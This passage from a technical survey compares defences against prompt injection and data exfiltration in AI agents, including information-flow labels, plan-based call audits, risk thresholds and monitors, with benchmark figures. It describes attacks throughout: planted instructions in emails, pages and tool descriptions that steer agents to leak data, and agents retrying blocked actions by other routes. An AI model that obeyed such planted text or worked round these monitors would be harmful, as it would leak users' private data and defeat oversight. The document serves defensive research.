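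If an address is not in the index, the system may tell the agent to try another site, or it may warn the user that the link is unverified and could share data from the conversation. The warning displays the address, which the user can copy or open. A new page or a personal sharing link would presumably trigger the same warning as an attempted data theft, because neither would be in the index. OpenAI does not report how often harmless links trigger the warning.

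The mechanism also covers navigation in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, which let the agent create and use small applications, take a similar approach with a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for consent.

OpenAI says that Safe Url is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. The company does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. The choice of a public address can also reveal information, as in Denning's implicit flows. For example, when an agent opens a page about a particular illness, the site's owner can learn that someone wanted to read about it.

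OpenAI has published a technical paper on how it mitigates data exfiltration through URLs. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, welcomed the paper's openness. The blogger had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023 and says there was little interest in fixing it then. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat and restricted image loading in May 2023.

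### One session under each scheme

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a customer's bug report in the mailbox, consult a public help page and open an issue in the public repository. The assistant reads the email first. It also tries to open a web address that contains text from the email. The table applies each design to the three calls that follow the read, assuming that every tool and piece of data is labeled accurately and that each design covers all three tools.

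| Scheme | Open the public help page | Open the address with text from the email | Post the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP annotations | May skip confirmation as read-only | May skip confirmation as read-only | May ask, since the tool writes |
| SEP-1913, with a rule against sending from private sessions | Block or ask | Block or ask | Block or ask |
| Toxic flow analysis | Warn about the mailbox-to-web path beforehand | Same warning | Warn about the mailbox-to-repository path beforehand |
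| Rule of Two | Allow if a trusted source supplied the address | Require supervision | Require supervision |
| Chrome's design | Allow if the site is relevant | Block unless the address is known and public | Ask the user |
| OpenPort | Run if the tool is rated low-risk | Run if the tool is rated low-risk | Save as a draft by default |
| Safe Url | Load if the address is in the index | Warn the user or redirect the agent | Outside the address check |

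The designs differ most in the middle column. MCP annotations and OpenPort's tiers apply to the tool as a whole, so they treat the harmless web request and the leaking one alike. SEP-1913 also treats them alike, but it errs in the other direction and stops both, because its marks record what the session has read, not what the request contains. Chrome and Safe Url can distinguish the two requests by checking the address. A developer can do the same by applying the Rule of Two as Meta does in its travel assistant example, where the assistant may not visit addresses it has constructed itself.

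The risk of the last call depends on whether the issue includes the customer's phone number, not on the destination, because the user did ask for an issue in that repository. None of the schemes determines this automatically. Most can ask a person to review the call, but that person then has to spot one line in a long bug report. The prompt is more useful if it shows that the line came from a private email, which SEP-1913's labels could indicate but a tool's risk tier could not.

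## Tests of systems that track where data came from

Labels can warn a reviewer that a line came from a private email, and software can also use them to decide whether a tool call goes ahead. Label creep, in which labels spread to more and more data, can leave the agent unable to do much. Most of the working systems avoid this by keeping risky text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. No attack has got past their policy checks in the main published tests, so the systems differ mostly in how many ordinary tasks the agent still finishes and how often it has to ask for permission.

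### How FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, consists of a planning model and ordinary software that tracks labels. Suppose Ana asks it to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. The session starts out trusted and public, because it contains only Ana's request.
2. The planner requests the emails. FIDES compares the label of each field, such as the date or the body, with the session's label. It shows the planner any field that would leave the session's label unchanged and stores the rest in variables. In place of an email's body, the planner sees only the name of a variable.
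3. The planner asks a second model to summarise the variables. This model can read the text but has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner requests a Slack message to the colleague and gives the new variable as the text. FIDES fills in the summary, checks the labels against the policy, and runs the call only if it passes.

The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading anything an outsider wrote. A policy can therefore require those two choices to be trusted and still allow untrusted text in the message. A planted instruction could spoil the summary, for example by emptying it, but could not change who receives it.

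In 2023, Willison proposed pairing a planner with an isolated model. FIDES hides only the data that would raise the session's label, so the planner can still use everything else.

When a task requires the planner to read the text, it can open the variable, but the session then takes on the variable's label. Costa and colleagues also designed a more limited form of inspection, in which the second model can return only yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. If the question is whether any email requests a meeting, the answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy could allow the planner to act on such an answer, although an attacker could still trigger an unwanted meeting. The researchers left this feature out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

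### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, and compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the planner's context. The completion rates below are averages over the four environments, calculated from the published figures.

| Agent with GPT-4o | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
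| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9% |
| Variables only, with no second model or inspection | Off | 0 | 46.5% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% |

Adding policy checks to the basic agent stopped the attacks but halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, the gap grew to 16 points because o1 was better at working with variables. Both o1 and the model in the first comparison date from 2024, so these completion rates are now mostly of historical interest.

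The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were bound to be correct for these attacks. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with the policy on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. When they reviewed such cases across all the agents, they found that the benchmark sometimes counted a call that the policy had blocked. They also excluded actions that the policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links, and attacks that only altered the text of an answer, so some untrusted text may still have reached the user.

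### Tasks that fail under strict tracking

Most of the tasks that strict tracking blocks require the agent to read something untrusted before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues call these data-dependent tasks. One example is paying a bill according to instructions in a file. Opening the untrusted file taints the session, and the FIDES policy then blocks the payment, as intended. Forwarding three emails is not data-dependent, because the agent can plan every step without reading them.

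About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks in AgentDojo are data-dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks. This explains why the basic agent's completion rate fell so far when the researchers turned on the checks, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it requested a list of channels it didn't need, which tainted the session. FIDES did worse than the basic agent with the same checks only in the travel environment, where it completed 41% of tasks against 73%. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted session as long as they leak nothing, so hiding the data made the work harder without preventing many blocks. With o1, FIDES completed 68%.

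An agent can also pass a task by guessing. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted subject line. It got credit for the task and broke no rule, but a careful person would have read the subject line first.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the plan from untrusted data more strictly. Its planner writes the plan as code, and a custom Python interpreter applies the security rules, as Ntousakis (2026) explains in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*. An isolated model handles untrusted text, much as in FIDES.

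According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable to read a result, but doing so restricts what it can do next. If Ana asks her assistant to work through a to-do list that arrived by email, CaMeL cannot let the list determine the plan. FIDES can read the list, but it then needs approval for any consequential step. Kolluri and colleagues consider the two systems' guarantees comparable. They estimate that strict enforcement reduces the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%, a figure that covers both systems.

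### Planning around the labels

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argued in February 2026 that this comparison makes labels look worse than they are. It doesn't let the protected agent ask for permission, and it assumes the unprotected agent never needs to. Many real agents already ask before they run code or delete files. If approvals are counted for every agent, one with labels has an advantage because it needs to ask only about calls that fail the policy.

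They therefore measure autonomy in two ways. Let v be the number of calls in a run that fail the policy and so need a person's approval. For n tasks:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / n

Task completion rate (TCR) is measured in two ways. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as many approvals as it needs. The second measure, human-in-the-loop load, adds up v over all completed tasks. No people took part in the tests, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request on a task that ended successfully.

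The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. Tool descriptions specify which policy applies to each tool, so the planner can predict which calls will fail. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make next. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents as trusted. If no consequential calls will follow, for example when it only has to read out a calendar entry, the planner can skip that request and let the session become untrusted.

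These are the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs:

| Agent with GPT-5 | Completed without approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval requests on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

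Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, and FIDES about one for every two. When nobody was available to give approvals, Prudentia lost only 7 points. This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, and much of it comes from the model. Older models apparently gain little from being told the rules. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and asked for about three times as many approvals.

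The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues argue that none could succeed because the policy would stop each harmful call and a careful person would reject it. They did run attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent uses imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on which of four models it used. It never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. With o4-mini, the newest of the four models, Prudentia completed 72.9% of the GitLab tasks and 63.9% of the Reddit tasks, while the basic agent completed 64.6% and 36.1%.

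WASP is an easy test for systems that track where data came from, because its users ask only for a comment or an upvote, and the agent can do both without reading what anyone else has posted.

The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, an average AgentDojo task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the environment. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

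### Flow control for the command shell

FLOWSH, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, applies the same kind of labels to shell commands. Nobody can reliably predict what a command will read or contact, so FLOWSH starts it inside a sandbox and updates its label as it runs:

label of command = session ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

The symbol ⊔ is the join from Denning's lattice, so the command inherits the restrictions of everything it has accessed. A monitor in the operating system records which files the command opens, and all network traffic goes through a proxy.

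FLOWSH checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take a request back. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. If the policy doesn't allow them, the user can accept or reject them as a set. FLOWSH also saves the label with each file, so a file from an untrusted website still counts as untrusted when another session opens it weeks later.

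The labels are deliberately cautious. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and everything from one server gets the same label. A site such as GitHub, which hosts the work of millions of people, therefore has a single level of trust.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks involving email, calendars, code and research papers, and built 19 attacks from them. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once planted text reached it. This tests the defence on its own, but doesn't measure how often such text would manipulate GPT-6.2 Sol. They ran every task three times in each of two settings. One had nobody to approve requests, and the other had a perfect approver who rejected every call the attacker had influenced and accepted all others.

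| Defence | Tasks completed, no approvals | Attack success rate, no approvals | Tasks completed, perfect approver | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, allows everything | 94.1% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0.0% | 47.1% | 0.0 |
| Labels on the agent only | 35.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
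| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

With the perfect approver, no attack succeeded against any of the defences, but FLOWSH requested approval much less often. In 39 of the 45 attacked runs where the planted text reached the model, FLOWSH's first request concerned the attack. An approver who has not already clicked through several harmless prompts may be more likely to notice the attack, but the researchers have not tested this on people.

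Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, and 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. Most of the failures came from a blocked network request or a call to an MCP server that needed approval. A typical case would be an agent that reads a stranger's bug report, consults a private repository and then has to post a reply, which is an ordinary job that involves the lethal trifecta. With approvals, FLOWSH completed 21 of the 27, so for now such jobs seem to need a person at some point.

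The problem arises less often in ordinary coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and no attacks, FLOWSH completed 61.8% without approvals, against 77.9% for the lax sandbox. With approvals, FLOWSH completed 67.8% and needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, while the lax sandbox completed 77.5% and needed 9.7. Some of FLOWSH's failures were unrelated to labels. 21 runs with approvals failed because FLOWSH ends every process when a command finishes, so it cannot leave a server running in the background. Across the two sets of tasks, completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer in FLOWSH than in the lax sandbox.

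In these tests, FLOWSH let a trusted session send private data anywhere, so it could have allowed accidental leaks like those Li and colleagues measured. An administrator can remove this exception, but Kim and colleagues expect this would mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks.

### Labels at an MCP gateway

FIDES and FLOWSH require changes to the agent or its shell. SAMOS, the subject of Ntousakis's master's thesis at Brown University, instead puts a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. Every tool call passes through the gateway, so a company can add it by editing the list of servers in the agent's settings.

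A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for what it writes. Each label is high or low. The gateway updates the session's label after each call and compares it with the next tool's labels. Optional annotations list the files, websites or programs a tool may use.

Ntousakis's thesis tests SAMOS on one attack, which Invariant Labs demonstrated against GitHub's MCP server. The agent reads an issue containing planted text in a public repository, and the gateway marks the session as low. The text then leads the agent to request a private repository, which is high, and the gateway blocks the request. Ntousakis concludes that SAMOS stops the attack and preserves the server's functions, but the thesis contains no benchmark scores or task completion rate to show that the functions are preserved.

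The rule that stopped the attack would probably also block a fair amount of legitimate work. In Denning's model, a session that has read public data may still read secret data, and the restriction applies when it tries to write to a public place. SAMOS instead blocked the read. A developer who asks an agent to look at a public bug report and find the cause in a private repository would be blocked too, even if the agent never published anything. SAMOS seems to use the "low" label to mean "untrusted", which it does not track separately.

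Labels on tools are also too coarse for GitHub, where one tool can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests having the server report the confidentiality of each result, or splitting the tool in two. The first option amounts to labelling data, which SAMOS was meant to avoid. The second relies on the agent to choose the right tool.

### Rephrasing, influence and memory

*Ghost in the Agent* argues that systems like FIDES miss much of what flows through an agent. It gives three examples:

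- A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, but in polished language. None of the original wording survives.
- A poisoned search result makes the agent send its findings to an outside address, although none of the result's text appears in the call.
- An agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory. Days later, another session retrieves it and puts it in a report. The second session has no record of where the forecast came from.

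NeuroTaint, the system the paper presents, looks for all three by examining the log after a run. It builds a graph of where each piece of data came from and keeps it between sessions. For each sensitive call, it looks for copied text, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the suspect source had contained something neutral.

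The researchers built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. In the other half, the agent uses both the source and the sink, but nothing passes between them. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Detector | Flows missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 13 (6.5%) | 16 (8.0%) |
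| FIDES, used as a detector | 92 (46.0%) | 106 (53.0%) |

FIDES did about as well as chance, but on a task it was not designed for. The researchers had it raise an alarm when there was a path from a source tool to a sink tool, then scored the alarm by whether data had actually moved along that path. In normal use, FIDES does not need to detect whether data moved. If the planner has read the poisoned search result, the session is untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential call whether or not the search result caused it. Rephrasing the text does not avoid the block, since the label covers everything the planner writes afterwards.

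Mistakes also have different consequences in auditing and enforcement. A false alarm in an audit wastes a reviewer's time, whereas in FIDES it can stop the user's task. The 106 false alarms are therefore better evidence of label creep than of weak security. A missed flow is worse in a system meant to prevent harm, but NeuroTaint does not do this, because it reports an email only after the agent has sent it. Since it blocks nothing during the run, it should not reduce task completion, though the paper does not measure this. The researchers describe enforcement during a run as complementary to NeuroTaint.

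There are other reasons to be careful with the numbers. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a problem with how it was connected than a limit of labelling. FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks by other researchers. TaintBench labels a scenario by its design, so some of the "missed" flows may never have happened. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, apparently because the model often refused to make the harmful call.

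The objection about memory is the strongest of the three, because a label that lasts only as long as the session cannot protect data the agent saves and reads again later. FLOWSH handles this for files by storing the label with the contents, and an agent's memory would need something similar.

The objections about rephrasing and influence also raise the question of how much influence should count. *GIF* (2026) points out that any word in a prompt may slightly affect any later word. A rule against all influence would therefore be too restrictive or require too much computation. The paper proposes measuring how strongly each passage changes the model's output and acting only on large effects. This could reduce label creep, but someone would have to decide how much influence is acceptable, and an attacker might need very little.

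Auditing after the fact also depends on a log that nobody has altered. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported any way to detect tampering with the log.

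## Tests of monitors that check some tool calls more strictly

Label-tracking systems have to follow data through the whole session. A simpler kind of monitor ignores most of the data and checks whether each tool call fits the task, usually with stricter rules for writing than for reading. Tests suggest that this preserves a good deal of the agent's useful work, but they provide weaker evidence that reads can safely go unchecked.

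### A plan made before the agent reads anything

Shavit's audit, published in November 2026, begins with one request to a language model, GPT-5.2. The model receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a catalogue of the available tools, but nothing the agent has read. It returns a plan with three kinds of rule:

- which tools each step of the task may use;
- limits on arguments, where the request itself fixes a value such as a recipient or date;
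- the order of the steps, where one needs the result of another.

Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in about six microseconds. Planted text cannot add a tool to the plan, because the plan exists before the agent reads anything.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and requests their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an outsider, and the unprotected agent followed it. The audit blocks that email because no step in the plan uses the email tool.

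The audit blocks a call if the tool is missing from the plan or if the call comes too early. If an argument breaks a limit, the audit only flags the call, which a company could then send to a reviewer.

Shavit also tested versions that do not audit the 44 local-read tools, which only read the user's own data. These versions still audit the web fetch tool because the address it requests can carry data out. Exempting that tool too raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%.

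### The cost of each rule

On 76 test tasks, the full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of benign tasks. A leaner version, which exempted local reads and had no ordering rules, had an attack success rate of 4.3% and blocked 8.8% of benign tasks. These two sets of results are not directly comparable. For the 3.3% figure, an attack counts as stopped if the audit objects to its first malicious call, even if that call only searches the mailbox. The 4.3% figure is measured from the first malicious call that is not a local read, which Shavit calls the harmful step. The 40% figure also includes tasks that were flagged but not blocked.

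The table uses the same measures for every version.

| Rules in force | Attack success at the harmful step | Benign tasks blocked | Benign tasks flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool list | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and argument limits | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Full audit, with ordering | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tool list, local reads exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
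| Tool list and argument limits, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |

The tool list accounts for most of the reduction in attacks. Argument limits more than halve the remaining attacks and block no extra tasks, although they produce many more flags. Ordering rules are a poor trade-off, because they stop only a few more attacks and nearly double the number of blocked tasks when nothing is exempt.

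Some false alarms are hard to avoid with any plan made in advance. At least 15% of the benign tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. The missing tool was often a harmless lookup, such as listing chat channels, so exempting local reads nearly halves the number of tasks that the tool list blocks.

### A second reviewer and a simpler filter

Shavit added another language model to review the calls that the audit flags or blocks. This reviewer receives the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and the disputed call. It does not receive anything the tools returned, so planted text can reach it only if the agent has copied the text into an argument. The reviewer can also run short pieces of code, for example to check whether a recipient's name appears in the request.

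With the leaner version of the audit, the reviewer approved 7 of 28 disputed benign calls and none of 226 harmful ones. The share of benign tasks with a flag or block fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the share with a block fell from 9.2% to 7.9%. Each review took about 3.6 seconds. The reviewer can't do much better without seeing the tools' output, because it can't tell whether an unfamiliar address came from the user's contacts or from an attacker.

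AgentDojo's built-in tool filter, a much simpler defence, did nearly as well as Shavit's audit. The filter has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent cannot use any others. In the benchmark's published logs, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs with the filter, and the agent completed 69.7% of benign tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. Shavit does not claim that his audit is better.

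The filter was tested in complete runs, whereas Shavit replayed logs of GPT-4o and worked out which calls his audit would have stopped. Replay overstates security and understates usefulness, because after a blocked call a real agent might find another way to complete the attack or the user's task.

His live pilot could not settle this. The planted text reached GPT-5.2 in all 20 runs, but no attack succeeded, so he did not go on to test the audit. His security figures therefore measure protection for an older agent that is easier to fool.

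The audit also relies on the requester being the real user. If an attacker takes over the account, the plans come from the attacker's requests, so the audit has no basis for raising an alert.

### RATION's limits and running counts

A plan for individual calls can miss harm that builds up. For example, planted text in a log could make an agent restart a service so often that it never stays up, even though the user may have authorised restarts. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with quantitative risk-based access control, which measures the risk of an agent's actions, adds it up over a task and compares the total with a threshold. The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

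RATION, which Perplexity developed with university researchers, works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a language model sorts past requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling. For each category, RATION records which tools the agent used in past benign runs. It also sets thresholds for total calls, write or execute calls, and tokens (the units of text a model processes), each at the 95th percentile of those runs.
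2. When a new request arrives, a model chooses its category and extracts any limits the user stated. "Email the report to Alice, using at most two messages" limits both the recipient and the number of emails.
3. Ordinary code checks every call. If a call breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the category's list, the code blocks it and tells the agent why.
4. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. The threshold then rises by half, so the agent can usually go ahead if it proposes the call again.

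RATION keeps a separate count for each quantity and does not score individual calls by risk. A write to a scratch file adds as much to its count as a large payment adds to its own. The exception is a user's spending limit, for which RATION can add up the amounts.

The write and execute categories come from *DRIFT* (2025), an earlier system that also plans in advance. *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark paper, explains that before DRIFT sees any tool output, it plans a sequence of calls, prepares a checklist for their arguments and labels each tool as read, write or execute. DRIFT can revise its plan during the task.

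### RATION's results

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. The most demanding is DTap, which covers 14 areas of work and uses attacks refined by an automated attacker.

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success, without and with RATION | Utility under attack, without and with | Benign utility, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7%, 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% | 80.7%, 80.4% |
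| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7%, 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% | 68.3%, 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5%, 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% | 86.0%, 83.6% |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8%, 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% | 77.8%, 80.0% |

The agent stayed about as useful as before. The largest fall in benign utility, on AgentDyn, was well within the margin of error. On DTap, only one of 13 other defences, the tool filter, had a lower attack success rate (11.2%), but the agent completed 29.0% of benign tasks with it.

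The filter also did much worse on AgentDojo here than in the logs Shavit used. It cut benign utility from 86.0% to 34.5%. The two tests used different models and probably different versions of the benchmark, and neither paper explains the gap. The filter depends entirely on one model's prediction of which tools a task needs, so its performance may vary a lot between models.

The three near-zero results involve attacks that newer agents mostly resist, at least on AgentDyn and AgentDojo. Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, because the attacks on those two benchmarks almost never worked on GPT-5.4. But 38.7% of the attacks on DTap worked on GPT-5.4, so newer agents can still be vulnerable to attacks that someone has refined.

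RATION's protection on DTap also varied by domain. Attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical tasks. In coding tasks it fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, while utility under attack fell from 97.5% to 85.4%. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives the rules less to check, which may explain some of the weakness in coding tasks.

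### Where RATION's protection comes from

Du and colleagues switched on the controls one at a time, using AgentDyn and DTap's telecom tasks.

| Controls in force | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn | Utility under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Stated limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus stated limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
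| Plus tool list from past runs | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection comes from limits in the user's request. The thresholds, which are the most distinctive part of the design, stopped no additional attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped some, but the agent also finished fewer tasks. Setting the thresholds at the 80th percentile or the maximum instead of the 95th percentile changed attack success by at most 0.4 percentage points.

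The thresholds may be more useful when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. In 12 web tasks where the requested page was missing, the unprotected agent often kept probing other addresses and did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, compared with none with RATION. In 18 tasks where a website limited the agent's requests, 11.1% of runs were unsafe without RATION and none were with it. Du and colleagues attribute these results to the running counts, but they did not test the controls separately on these tasks, and the samples are small.

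RATION needs records of similar work. In the main tests, these came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which is probably a closer match than most companies could expect. When Du and colleagues used made-up requests instead, attack success hardly changed, but benign utility on ASB fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A company's own logs might also contain unnoticed attacks, and the tools used in those attacks would then be on the approved list.

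Attackers who could adapt to RATION raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All of these successful adaptive attacks changed a tool's description, which RATION assumes is trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and let the attackers try again, they succeeded 1.2% of the time. A company that installs MCP servers from strangers would need a similar safeguard.

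### Remembering what the monitor has refused

A blocked agent may try to do the same thing another way, perhaps with a script instead of a delete command. A monitor that judges each call separately might miss the connection. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway for coding agents that records the effects it has refused during a session. The gateway checks what each new call would do and what it would affect against that record, so changing the tool or wording does not hide a repeat. ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026), also records refused calls, in a graph that shows where data came from.

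ClawSentry uses a score to help decide how closely to review a call:

B = w₁₂₃ max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + w₄D₄ + w₅D₅

S = B(1 + λD₆/3)

D₁ is the danger of the tool, D₂ is the sensitivity of its target, and D₃ is the danger of the command. D₄ reflects recent risky decisions in the session, D₅ reflects distrust of the agent, and D₆ measures signs of planted instructions. The w terms and λ are weights. Taking the maximum of the first three avoids counting one danger several times. Because D₂ depends on the target, reading a file of passwords scores higher than reading an ordinary file.

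ClawSentry settles most tool calls with fixed rules. The rest go to a language model or, if necessary, to a second reviewer that can investigate but cannot change anything. In one set of tests, ClawSentry made 13.8 model-based reviews per 100 calls.

The ClawSentry tests used malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. Across five agents, attacks succeeded 33.5% to 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and 9.1% to 15.0% of the time with it. Agents with clean skills still completed 98.7% of their tasks. Part of the protection came from inspecting each package before its first use, which a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot do.

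Removing ClawSentry's memory of refused effects raised attack success from 12.7% (7 of 55 runs) to 19.3% (11 of 57). With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that the memory helps. None of the attacks were designed with ClawSentry in mind, although the memory is meant to stop attackers who expect a refusal.

### Estimating risk from inside the model

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to predict the risk of a tool call from the model's internal activity just before it acts. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on that activity in two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the task needs a tool, and another rates the next call as low, medium or high risk.

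The risk probes were right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. Most calls in the test were low-risk, so this is only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. On macro-F1, a measure that gives each risk level equal weight and where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.64 and 0.62. They recognised about 70% of the high-risk calls.

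The study used keywords to set the correct answers, rating most lookups as low-risk and logins, outgoing messages and dangerous commands as high-risk. A gateway that can see the proposed call could apply those keywords directly, without a probe. A probe would be more valuable if it detected something the call does not reveal, such as whether planted text influenced the call, but the study did not test that. The risk probe performed worse on a second benchmark.

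### Whether reads can go unchecked

Shavit exempts local reads because the monitor still checks the later write. The exemption left attack success exactly the same on his harmful-step measure, but that measure ignores malicious local reads, so letting them through could hardly have changed it. When attack success is measured by the first malicious call instead, the exemption raised it from 5.5% to 13.4% for the version without ordering rules. Shavit introduced the harmful-step measure after noticing this difference, and he reports both measures.

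The harmful step is probably the better measure on AgentDojo, because nearly every attack there ends with a write or an outside request. This also makes AgentDojo poorly suited to studying harm from reading alone.

The argument for the exemption works well when the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task. If the user asked for a list of guests, an email to a stranger is out of place regardless of what the agent has read. The argument also requires that exempt tools send nothing out, which the label "read" does not guarantee. *Silent Egress* (2026) shows that tool calls can leak data through network requests even when the agent's text reveals nothing. RATION's labels are ambiguous here because a web fetch fits its definitions of both a read and an execute call, and the model that assigns the labels has to choose one.

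Checking the later write is much less effective when planted text changes the task the user asked for, because the write is then in the plan and only its content is wrong. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested such attacks against DRIFT and Progent, another system that checks calls against rules. The two systems blocked between 0.0% and 9.7% of the altered calls. In one set of runs with the model GLM-5, DRIFT blocked none of 26 attacks, 24 of which took effect.

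DRIFT offered some protection, mostly by filtering what the agent read. Its filter completely removed the planted text in 52.7% to 59.5% of the cases it examined, and it deleted legitimate material in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs. Against this kind of attack, intervening when the agent read data worked better than intervening when it wrote data.

Shavit's audit would probably have similar trouble. About 61% of the steps in its plans put no limits on arguments, because the request doesn't determine what the arguments should be. If a user asks the agent to pay the amount on a bill, for example, the plan cannot contain that amount.

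A write can also have the right tool and recipient but include data that the recipient should not see. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes checking, before a call runs, where each part of an argument came from. Its monitor takes the permitted destination and the data's authorisation from trusted records rather than from the model's output. This reintroduces much of the tracking that FIDES and CaMeL do, and the need to label the data.

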